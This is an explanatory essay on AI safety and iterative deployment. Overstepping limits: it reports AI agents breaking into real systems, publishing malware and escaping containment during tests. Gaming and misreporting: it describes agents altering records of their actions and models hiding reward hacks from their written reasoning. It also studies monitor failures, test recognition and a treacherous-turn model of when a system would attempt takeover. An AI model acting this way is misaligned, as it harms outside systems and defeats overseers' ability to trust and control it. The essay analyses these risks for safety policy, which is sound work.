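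OpenAI paused some training and changed its monitoring. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had previously watched only its "highest risk workloads" closely. Automated monitors are now supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must stop the run. In June, staff knew that the alarm was real but did not think it serious enough to stop the test. The new rule would have required them to stop it. The new safeguards add about 20% to the computing cost of some training. Frequent false alarms would increase the cost further and could tempt people to loosen the rule.

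Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. According to The Decoder, METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the findings. METR's proposal resembles aviation's reporting system but lacks its legal protection. A pilot who reports a mistake can usually avoid a fine, whereas California is using what OpenAI told investigators about its incidents as evidence in court. METR acknowledges that its own report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in.

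### Four incidents at Anthropic

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems too. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such incidents across six runs. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen test runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

The search missed a fourth incident, a January break-in that went unnoticed for about seven months until Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review turned up no other case as serious.

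In all four incidents, a model was doing a security exercise that required breaking into a fictional target. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the outside company that set up the exercise had mistakenly left the connection open. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real systems for simulated ones. In its September assessment, Anthropic was more critical, concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing the task, which it calls biased reasoning, and had been willing to do harm to finish it.

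The assessment gives the most detail on Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but it usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In another incident, an unreleased model stopped once it realized that its target was real. When Anthropic reran that case from various points, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. A manager who saw only the original run could have taken it as proof that the model was safe, much as NASA's managers were reassured when a shuttle returned.

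Small failures can show what kind of failure is coming without showing how large it will be. Anthropic had already published milder examples of both problems. Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' passwords and other credentials. These examples apparently shared a cause with the incidents, yet Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning that the problem could become this serious.

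Anthropic has since tightened its monitoring and its rules for outside testers, and added tests that imitate the incidents. In one of these tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. Better isolation therefore removes one cause of such incidents without changing how the model behaves.

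### When the warning goes away and the danger stays

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs of trouble. The text is useful only while models write down what they are doing. Google accidentally tested this when a training run penalized a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) cover the result, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures.

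The training run concerned reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the 26% increase applies to the shortcuts themselves, it took 126 at the end and mentioned about 80, so the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. On these figures, the number of mentioned shortcuts fell by only about 10%, so the model also seems to have written less about each one.

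This was a small run that Google did not use for any product. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google discovered the effect because it could examine the solutions separately. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

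Anthropic tested new monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Those that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's claims about a simulation led them to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Other monitors, which watch and block actions as they happen, caught the behavior reliably.

Developers can also lack the tests they need. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for this ability did not yet exist.

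### Models that recognize a test

AI models can often tell that they are being tested, for example because a scenario is too neat. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Suppose a model misbehaves in every test that it fails to recognize and in none of the others. Its chance of a clean record then follows the earlier formula, with the share of unrecognized tests replacing the failure rate. If that share is 1%, the model has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests, so the tests would probably expose it. At 0.1% the chance is 74%, and at zero it is 100% however many tests the developer runs. The number of tests that the model mistakes for real use therefore matters more than the total. Assuming independence also probably overstates the chance of exposing the model, since a model that recognizes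 one test will probably recognize others built the same way.

The models in the Anthropic incidents made the opposite mistake, at least by their own account. They treated the real world as a test and behaved worse because of it. This makes the follow-up tests hard to interpret. In those tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better in a real system, or they might convince themselves that it is simulated too. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer, so its answers to investigators depended partly on who it thought would see them.

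### Waiting until it could succeed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more deliberate version of this problem, which he called the treacherous turn, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a system with hostile aims would cooperate while it was weak, because if it acted on those aims early, it would fail and people would correct it or shut it down. It would act only when it was strong enough to win.

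Whether waiting pays depends on what it costs. Suppose a system gets one attempt to seize control, and its chance of success t years from now is p(t). Each year there is a chance r that its developers replace it before it acts. If it cares only about succeeding, it picks the year that maximizes

(1 − r)ᵗ × p(t).

Suppose the chance of success starts at 1% and rises to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32%, 60%, 90% and 95% in the following years.

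| Yearly chance of replacement | When the system acts | Chance that the attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Year 7 | 90% |
| 40% | Year 6 | 60% |
| 55% | At once | 1% |

With a 20% chance of replacement, the system would choose to behave well for seven years and then suddenly make an attempt that probably succeeds. With a 55% chance, it would do better to try immediately, and 99 times in 100 it would fail and give people a warning. Replacing models often could therefore produce early warnings that a patient system would not give. That works only if the system cares about its own survival. If it expects its successors to share its aims, replacement does little to hinder those aims, and it can still wait.

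There are other reasons to doubt that the first attempt would be competent. The system would need stable long-term aims, a good estimate of its own strength and the ability to hide its intentions as soon as it formed them. Developers release many models of different strengths, and a weaker one might try too early. But an early failure by one model would help only if people understood it and later models had the same flaw. Later models may also read about the failure in their training data and learn what gets a model caught.

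The incidents of 2026 fit reckless agents better than a system waiting for a chance to do harm. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. The agents at OpenAI did look for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the records it checked, but the agents seem to have done this to pass the test. These cases are precursors of harm by reckless agents, but people can learn much less from them about a system that is waiting. The absence of hostile attempts is also weak evidence that no such system exists, because a waiting system would not have made any yet.

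Even in a model that has never tried anything hostile, developers could still test for the abilities that a system waiting to act would need, such as recognizing tests, controlling its written reasoning and altering records. A waiting system might hide these abilities too, so the tests could miss them. A model that has them may have no hostile aims, so finding them would indicate a hazard without showing that the model will cause harm.

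### HAWK

HAWK, a digital signature scheme, failed suddenly in 2026 although experts had spent two years trying to break it. Digital signatures prove who sent a message, and HAWK's designers meant it to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate to become an American standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in the field. The computing cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of finding a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

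People who followed the research closely had partly expected the attack on HAWK, a cryptographic method. Researchers had already proved that an attack would be possible if anyone could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's co-designer Léo Ducas counts three or four earlier attacks that "came very close". Daan van Gent, who had worked on one, thinks only a modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

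Cryptographers usually gain confidence in a scheme each time it survives an attack, which makes sense when the attack gets nowhere. An attack that nearly works is closer to a damaged O-ring, and three or four of them might have been a reason to trust the scheme less. This is easier to see afterwards, because nobody knew beforehand that the missing step was small or even possible.

The jump did no harm because nobody was using HAWK yet. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on July 28, and the designers withdrew the scheme from the competition. SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, had also failed late in an earlier American competition, when researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop. Neither competition's organizers needed to predict the failure, because they had kept the candidates out of use while others tried to break them.

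## Correcting in steps: the dispute over iterative deployment

Cryptographers can let a candidate scheme fail because nobody depends on it yet. The leading AI developers take more risk. In what is called iterative deployment, they release systems in steps, often to a few people first, and use what they learn from each system to make the next one safer. Critics think this cannot work for a technology that might cause a catastrophe, because the most important lesson would come too late.

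### When trial and error works

Trial and error reduces a risk only under certain conditions:

- People survive the error with enough left to try again.
- They can see that something went wrong.
- They can trace it to a cause.
- They can fix the cause faster than the harm grows.

A cook who oversalts the soup meets all four conditions. A builder who used asbestos in 1950 did not, because the illnesses took decades to appear, and by then asbestos was widespread in buildings. A sudden failure can also meet the conditions. When a fuse blows, the electrician survives, finds the cause and replaces the fuse.

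### Wildavsky and Bostrom

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a well-known case for trial and error in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He objected to what he called trial without error, the rule that nobody may try something new until they can show that it is harmless. Often nobody can show this without trying it, so the rule blocks things that would have made people safer as well as things that would have hurt them. One of his examples is jogging, which raises the chance of a heart attack during the run and lowers it for the rest of the day. Wildavsky also thought people were bad at predicting which dangers they would face. If they spend heavily on preventing dangers that never arrive, they have less left to recover from one that does.

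He accepted prevention where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. He also discussed an objection from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who had argued that learning by doing was unsuitable for nuclear power because this approach works only when errors are small and people can recognize and correct them quickly.

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom wrote of such risks, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before seeing it happen.

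A simple calculation shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose each trial of a technology has a 1% chance of ruin. The chance of getting through 100 trials is then about 37%. If people also learn enough from each trial to cut the next one's risk by a tenth, the chance rises to about 90%. The learning Wildavsky describes accounts for that increase, but it has to come from smaller errors with the same cause as the ruinous one, not from the ruinous error itself.

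Bostrom's argument therefore rules out learning from the catastrophe itself, but not from earlier events. It depends more on irreversibility than on speed, since nobody could learn from an extinction afterwards, even a slow one. Whether AI can be made safe in steps then depends on whether smaller errors that people can learn from happen first, and whether those lessons still apply to the system that could do the worst harm.

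### OpenAI's continuous world

OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive in a single moment when its systems went from solving toy problems to changing the world. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains why the company changed its mind. Its argument has roughly four premises:

1. AGI will be one point in a series of systems that become steadily more useful.
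2. In such a series, people can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe.
3. Theory and laboratory tests miss things, so some lessons come only from real use.
4. Gradual release gives society time to adapt.

OpenAI concludes from these that deployment helps safety. Under its old view, the company could only practice for a single decisive moment by treating weak systems with extra caution. It did this in 2019, when it at first withheld the language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

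The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which OpenAI qualifies. It writes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones that developers train differently. OpenAI also expects that some future models might be too risky to release. In that case it might test them in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users, or release tools the AI had built while keeping the AI itself in-house.

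### A steep trend is still a trend

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants companies to stop building superintelligence, published *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* in a series where authors speak only for themselves. The response points out that forecasters call progress continuous when new results fall on the trend line from past data, even if that line is very steep. OpenAI seems to take comfort in continuity as though it meant slow progress, yet it also expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s.

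The author reads this as centuries of change in a few years. That slightly overstates the claim, because OpenAI wrote only that the transformation would start within a few years. But the main objection still holds, because being able to predict an upheaval doesn't make it manageable.

The MIRI essay also criticizes OpenAI's hope that more capable AI will help align its successors. An AI capable of aligning them might also be capable of causing a catastrophe. Nobody knows what level of ability each would require, or how far apart the two levels are, if they differ at all.

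Google DeepMind states its assumptions more clearly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. The paper sets no limit on how fast capabilities could advance in calendar time, because AI might automate AI research and speed up its own development.

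Suppose each doubling of inputs brings the same modest improvement. The first doubling takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before: 6 months, then 3, then 1.5. Progress is continuous in DeepMind's sense, but from the third doubling on, a developer who needs three and a half months to correct a flaw can't do it within a single doubling. No matter how many doublings follow, they all happen within two years of the start.

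Shah and colleagues accept this consequence. They warn that acceleration could leave "very little calendar time in which to notice and react", and they expect to hand more of the safety work to AI. They also agree with Bostrom that developers cannot wait to observe the worst harms before deciding how to prevent them. Because they assume continuity, they plan only for the next few increases in scale and leave the new dangers of superintelligence to later research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, calls this assumption "scary as all hell". DeepMind's researchers themselves say that if AI went in one step from chatbots to replacing all human work, they would very likely have missed some major problem.

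### Smooth progress and sudden harm

Even if capabilities grow smoothly, the harm they cause may not. For example, an attack might need 20 steps in a row, each with the same independent chance of success.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Successful attacks are very rare until the attacker is about 80% reliable at each step, and then they increase rapidly, but testing the steps separately shows the attacker improving all along. Capability can also advance abruptly without doing harm, as it did in the attack on the HAWK signature scheme.

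People who favor iteration can reply that targets differ in strength. An attack that needs only five steps succeeds about a third of the time when each step works 80% of the time. Weakly defended companies would then suffer break-ins well before anyone could take down a national power grid, which would provide the warning. The AI incidents of 2026 look somewhat like this. The reply works less well for a world takeover. Individual firms and governments could fall first, but there is only one human civilization, and a system that understood its chances might not make the weaker attempts.

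### The first system that could win

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI center their argument on the divide between the period before any AI system could overpower humanity and the period after. They argue that engineers can experiment only in the first period, but the methods they develop have to work in the second, where conditions differ in at least one important respect, which is that the system could now overpower humanity. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but usually cannot repair after launch.

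The argument applies even if capabilities grow gradually, because a model only slightly stronger than the last one could pass the point where people can still stop it. Developers also can't fully reproduce that situation in a test, because a model in a test has no real chance of taking over and may well detect this.

How much this matters depends on how often fixes carry over to the stronger system. Suppose a developer has fixed 20 flaws, and each fix independently has a 98% chance of still working in that system. The chance that all 20 work is about 67%. In ordinary engineering that would be a good start, because someone could repair the one or two fixes that failed. If the first failure is fatal, the developer faces about a 33% chance of disaster.

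This is a strong argument against relying on iteration alone, but it doesn't establish that the lessons will fail. A failed fix wouldn't always lead a system to seize power, and if it did, a second safeguard might stop the system. Smaller steps between models should also make fixes more likely to carry over. The point at which a system could overpower people depends on how well they defend themselves, possibly with the help of other AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers understand their models too poorly for any of this to help enough. OpenAI concedes part of their case with the phrase "useful but not definitive". The two sides differ mostly over how much a developer should risk on lessons of that kind.

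### How many corrections fit

Suppose a flaw first becomes visible at one level of capability and would become catastrophic at M times that level. If capability doubles every T months, the number of corrections that fit in between is

n = T × log₂(M) / (d + c + r),

where d is the time to detect the flaw, c the time to decide what to do, and r the time to repair it.

One measure of a model's capability is its time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for the evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software, compared with METR's early 2025 estimate of about seven months.

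Suppose a flaw appears in models that can do 10-hour tasks and would be catastrophic in models that can do 80-hour tasks. Task length has to double three times to get from one to the other, which takes 10.8 months at the current rate. If a developer takes a month to detect the flaw, two weeks to decide what to do and two months to retrain and test the model, each correction takes about three and a half months, so there is time for three. The table also shows a quick correction that takes one month and a slow one in which detection alone takes seven months, as it did for the January break-in by one of Anthropic's models.

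| Time per correction | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 21 | 10 | 5 |
| 3.5 months | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 9.5 months | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column may become relevant. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research there. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the change, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers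 move faster.

AI can also shorten the corrections. If it halved the time for detection and repair in the example but people still took two weeks to decide, each correction would take two months. With capability doubling every 1.8 months, two corrections would fit instead of one, but still not three, because people would decide no faster. Courts and legislatures are even slower. A law that takes two years to pass would arrive after time horizons had grown about a hundredfold.

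These figures are illustrative, because time horizons measure how long a task a model can do, which is only loosely related to how much harm it could cause. M is the least well-supported number. If M were 1.5, meaning the flaw became catastrophic at 1.5 times the level where it was first visible, the developer would have about two months, which is too short for even one three-and-a-half-month correction. If M were 1, the developer would have no time at all, however slow progress was. This is what the MIRI essay means by unknown thresholds, and a smooth trend in capability can't be used to estimate M.

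### A correction that worked

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) gives a detailed example of iteration going well. It describes a model that the company built to work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring, and it began to do things that no earlier test had revealed.

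Previous models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it was taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published the result. In another case, it got past a security check and openly said so in its comments and written reasoning. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually, but not when someone considered where the whole sequence was heading.

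OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model was worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, so it trained that ability. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it for a person to review. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, after several weeks, reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

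All four conditions for trial and error seem to have held. Few people were using the model, they were watching it, and its reasoning showed what it was trying to do. OpenAI then fixed the problem before giving more people access. The cause might be harder to see next time if a model's written reasoning hides its aims. According to Forlini, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company designs its training to make this less likely.

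However, the replay used situations OpenAI already knew about, and the model does not always repeat its behavior. One of the "low-severity" actions the monitor missed was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop. The command had no effect only because it timed out. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission but could not take it back, because other contestants had seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. The spread of a training trick was harmless, but a dangerous discovery could have spread in the same way.

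### Two pauses

The same day, OpenAI worked out that agents in its security tests had broken into Hugging Face. The company had learned that persistent models look for ways around restrictions, but had not yet applied the lesson everywhere it ran such models.

OpenAI slowed its model development in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI cited the break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest threshold for hacking ability in its safety policy. It extended monitoring to all training and testing that gave tools to models above a certain capability. Many projects had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, and safety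 research had priority. OpenAI describes the cost and delay as great, which suggests that the pause had a real effect on its work.

Another model got out a month later, on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The internal research model found a gap in the filtering that should have kept it offline, and used that gap to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

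OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models until October 1. It abandoned the model involved and planned to train a replacement from scratch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that by November, frontier training had no live internet access and a central system could cut off a run's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools.

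The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, less than a quarter of METR's doubling time, and applied to only one company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the length of a delay matters less than whether developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, expected the length of the effort to depend on market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public.

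A joint slowdown might relieve that pressure, but it carries legal risks. TechSpot reports that a call from the heads of both companies to slow development has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

### What each side would have predicted

A supporter of iteration would have expected models to fail in new ways, the failures to be small at first, developers to notice them, and safeguards to improve, which is roughly what happened. Yudkowsky and Soares would have expected much the same, because their argument concerns a system strong enough to win, and none of these models was that strong. If one side had given such a year an 80% chance and the other 90%, the year should shift the odds between the two views by a factor of only 1.125.

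A better test of the two positions is whether a fix in one setting prevents a failure in the next, and the record on this is mixed. OpenAI's repairs to its long-running model did not protect the security tests, and the August measures did not prevent the September escape. Each failure happened somewhere the last repair had not covered. OpenAI did get faster at detection. It took about a week to connect the July break-in with its own agents, but in September its monitor raised the alarm in 15 minutes. Anthropic's newer models also did better than Mythos 5 in the tests that imitate its incidents, though still not well.

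Limited use did reveal problems that tests had missed, which is good evidence for OpenAI's third premise. The evidence is weaker for the second premise, that learning from one system makes the next one safe, and OpenAI seems to have become less confident of it. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also noted that new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which is close to what its critics had said.

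Larger surprises would be more informative. If a flaw that developers thought they had fixed kept returning in stronger models, supporters of iteration should lose confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares should become somewhat less confident if fixes kept working across large increases in capability, in situations the models could not recognize as tests. Neither result would settle what happens at the point Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most.

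### Slow harms that people see and leave alone

The case for gradual change also assumes that people correct the errors they see. The MIRI essay quotes a 1954 advertisement in which tobacco companies questioned the statistics linking smoking to lung cancer, and a 1997 one in which Mobil said that scientists would probably know more about global warming within a decade. It uses them to criticize OpenAI's appeal to uncertainty, but both also concern harms that built up gradually. Large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, and more than 40% of American adults still smoked in 1965. Yearly global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about 50% higher than when Mobil's advertisement appeared.

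In both cases there was plenty of time, and researchers could measure the damage. But it was hard to trace one person's cancer or one flood to a particular company, and the companies best placed to act had the most to lose.

Small losses can also leave nobody with enough reason to complain. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from a practice that costs each of a million people $20. The total harm is twice the profit, but hardly anyone will sue over $20, so the practice probably continues. If the same $20 million loss hit one small town in an afternoon, there would be an investigation within days. California took four months to sue over the Hugging Face break-in, which did limited damage. A sudden loss that people survive can therefore be easier to correct than a slow one, because people know when it happened and who caused it, and they have a reason to act.

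Gradual disempowerment would be harder to correct than smoking, because each step would also weaken the people who might object. Testing and retraining models would do little about it. Shah and colleagues exclude from their plan such structural risks, in which many people and AI systems together cause harm that no single one could have prevented. They explain that the remedies often require new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create by changing its models.

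## Choosing policy before the event

A coastal town that loses a meter of beach a year can measure the erosion and adjust its policy. It might build a wall for the erosion it expects, then raise the wall ten years later if the sea has moved faster. If its first guess is poor, the town suffers ten years of extra damage. A town below a dam with a constant chance of bursting has no such gradual damage to measure. If it knows the hazard rate, the best amount to spend on safety stays the same every year until the dam bursts, even after a decade without a burst.

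### What a lower hazard is worth

Suppose something yields a benefit of v a year. People discount the future at a rate r of 2% a year, and a hazard h of 1% a year threatens to end the benefit permanently. The chance that the benefit survives to year t is exp(−ht), and a dollar in that year is worth exp(−rt) today, so the present value is

V = v / (r + h) = v / 0.03 = 33.3v.

The hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Halving the hazard raises the value to v/0.025, or 40v. People should therefore be willing to give up as much as 6.7 years of benefit once for that reduction, or a sixth of the benefit every year for as long as it lasts.

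They would struggle to confirm afterwards that the money was well spent. The chance of a quiet year is 99% without the measure and 99.5% with it. By the 20-to-1 standard used earlier for disaster records, telling the two rates apart would take about 595 quiet years. Meanwhile the accounts would show the cost every year and no gain. An official who canceled the program would have a 61% chance of seeing no disaster in the next fifty years.

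The case for spending therefore depends on estimating h from another source, such as a model or a record of smaller failures. If the true hazard were 0.1% instead of 1%, halving it would be worth only about 1.2v.

### When waiting for information pays

Economists have a precise argument for waiting to learn more when nobody knows the hazard. It began with *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974).

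Suppose a developer can flood a valley for a reservoir worth $100 million. The untouched valley is equally likely to be worth nothing or $180 million, so its average value is $90 million, less than the reservoir's. But if a study will reveal the valley's value next year, the developer can wait, then build if the valley is worth nothing and preserve it if it is worth $180 million. That plan is worth $140 million on average, $40 million more than building now, so waiting is better if the delay costs less than $40 million. Economists call this gain quasi-option value.

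The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, gives three conditions under which there is value in keeping options open: uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn more. It adds that the cost of a policy can be irreversible too. A town can't sell a sea wall that turns out to be unnecessary, so keeping options open sometimes means delaying a precaution.

The argument also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. With a jump risk, the most informative event is often the disaster itself. Suppose the dam's hazard is either 0.1% or 2% a year, with equal chances, and the town postpones repairs for ten years to see which. Ten years without a flood would shift the odds only from even to about 1.2 to 1 in favor of the lower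 rate. If the true rate is 2%, the town would have faced an 18% chance of a flood while it waited.

Although option value is a good reason to delay a dangerous step while people study it, the town would do better to lower the water level while engineers inspect the dam. Option value is a poor reason to delay a precaution like this, because the danger continues during the inspection.

Anthropic's new waiting period is a small but useful delay. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, announced in November 2026 that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) quotes his reasons, including giving human researchers more time to study the model first. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, and Anthropic is also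 delaying the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog. A driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop, and Häggström thinks Anthropic has offered to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous level, which he considers optimistic, so six waits of 14 days would add 84 days.

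If the danger lies at a certain level of capability, reaching that level more slowly doesn't make it safer. The extra time helps only if researchers use it to find where that level is or to develop better ways to stop before reaching it. Two weeks might be enough to run known tests on a new model, but Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of the break-ins by its own models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

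### Several catastrophes at once

A government that values each precaution separately can choose badly. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that even if averting each of several catastrophes on its own is worth more than it costs, averting all of them may not be.

In their model, averting catastrophe i costs a permanent share τᵢ of everyone's consumption, and people would give up at most a share wᵢ to avert it alone. Suppose a dollar becomes four times as valuable when consumption halves. The best set of catastrophes to avert is then the one that maximizes

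(1 + the sum of wᵢ/(1 − wᵢ)) / (the product of 1/(1 − τᵢ)).

The benefits add up while the costs multiply, because each new project takes money from people the earlier projects have already made poorer. For example, five identical catastrophes might each have a w of 20% and a τ of 15%.

| Number averted | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.998 |

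Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but society should pay for only two, and paying for all five is slightly worse than paying for none. The effect nearly disappears when each project costs a tiny share of consumption, as most do. Martin and Pindyck apply their rule to seven dangers: a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* reproduces their map of the results, which shows that the best set to avert depends in a complicated way on how much people dislike risk and how patient they are.

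Precautions can also be worth more together than apart. If two separate hazards of 1% a year each threaten the benefit in the first example, the benefit is worth v/0.04, or 25v. Removing one hazard adds 8.3v, and removing the other as well adds another 16.7v. If each removal costs 10v, neither hazard is worth removing alone, but removing both costs 20v and adds 25v. Similarly, protecting people from one fatal danger is worth more when another is less likely to kill them.

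### Losses without a limit

These calculations assume that the expected loss is finite. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem, which gives conditions under which it is infinite.

Keep the assumption that a dollar is worth four times as much when consumption halves. It is then worth 100 times as much when consumption falls to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much at a hundredth. Suppose there is a 1% chance of falling to a tenth, and each further tenfold fall is a tenth as likely as the one before. The contributions to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future are

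0.01 × 100 = 1, then 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, then 100, then 1,000,

and so on without end. People would give up almost everything today to have a guaranteed dollar later. To keep the total finite, the probability must shrink by more than a factor of 100 at each step. Weitzman showed that it does not shrink fast enough if people have to estimate the spread of outcomes from limited data, because their uncertainty about the spread fattens the tail.

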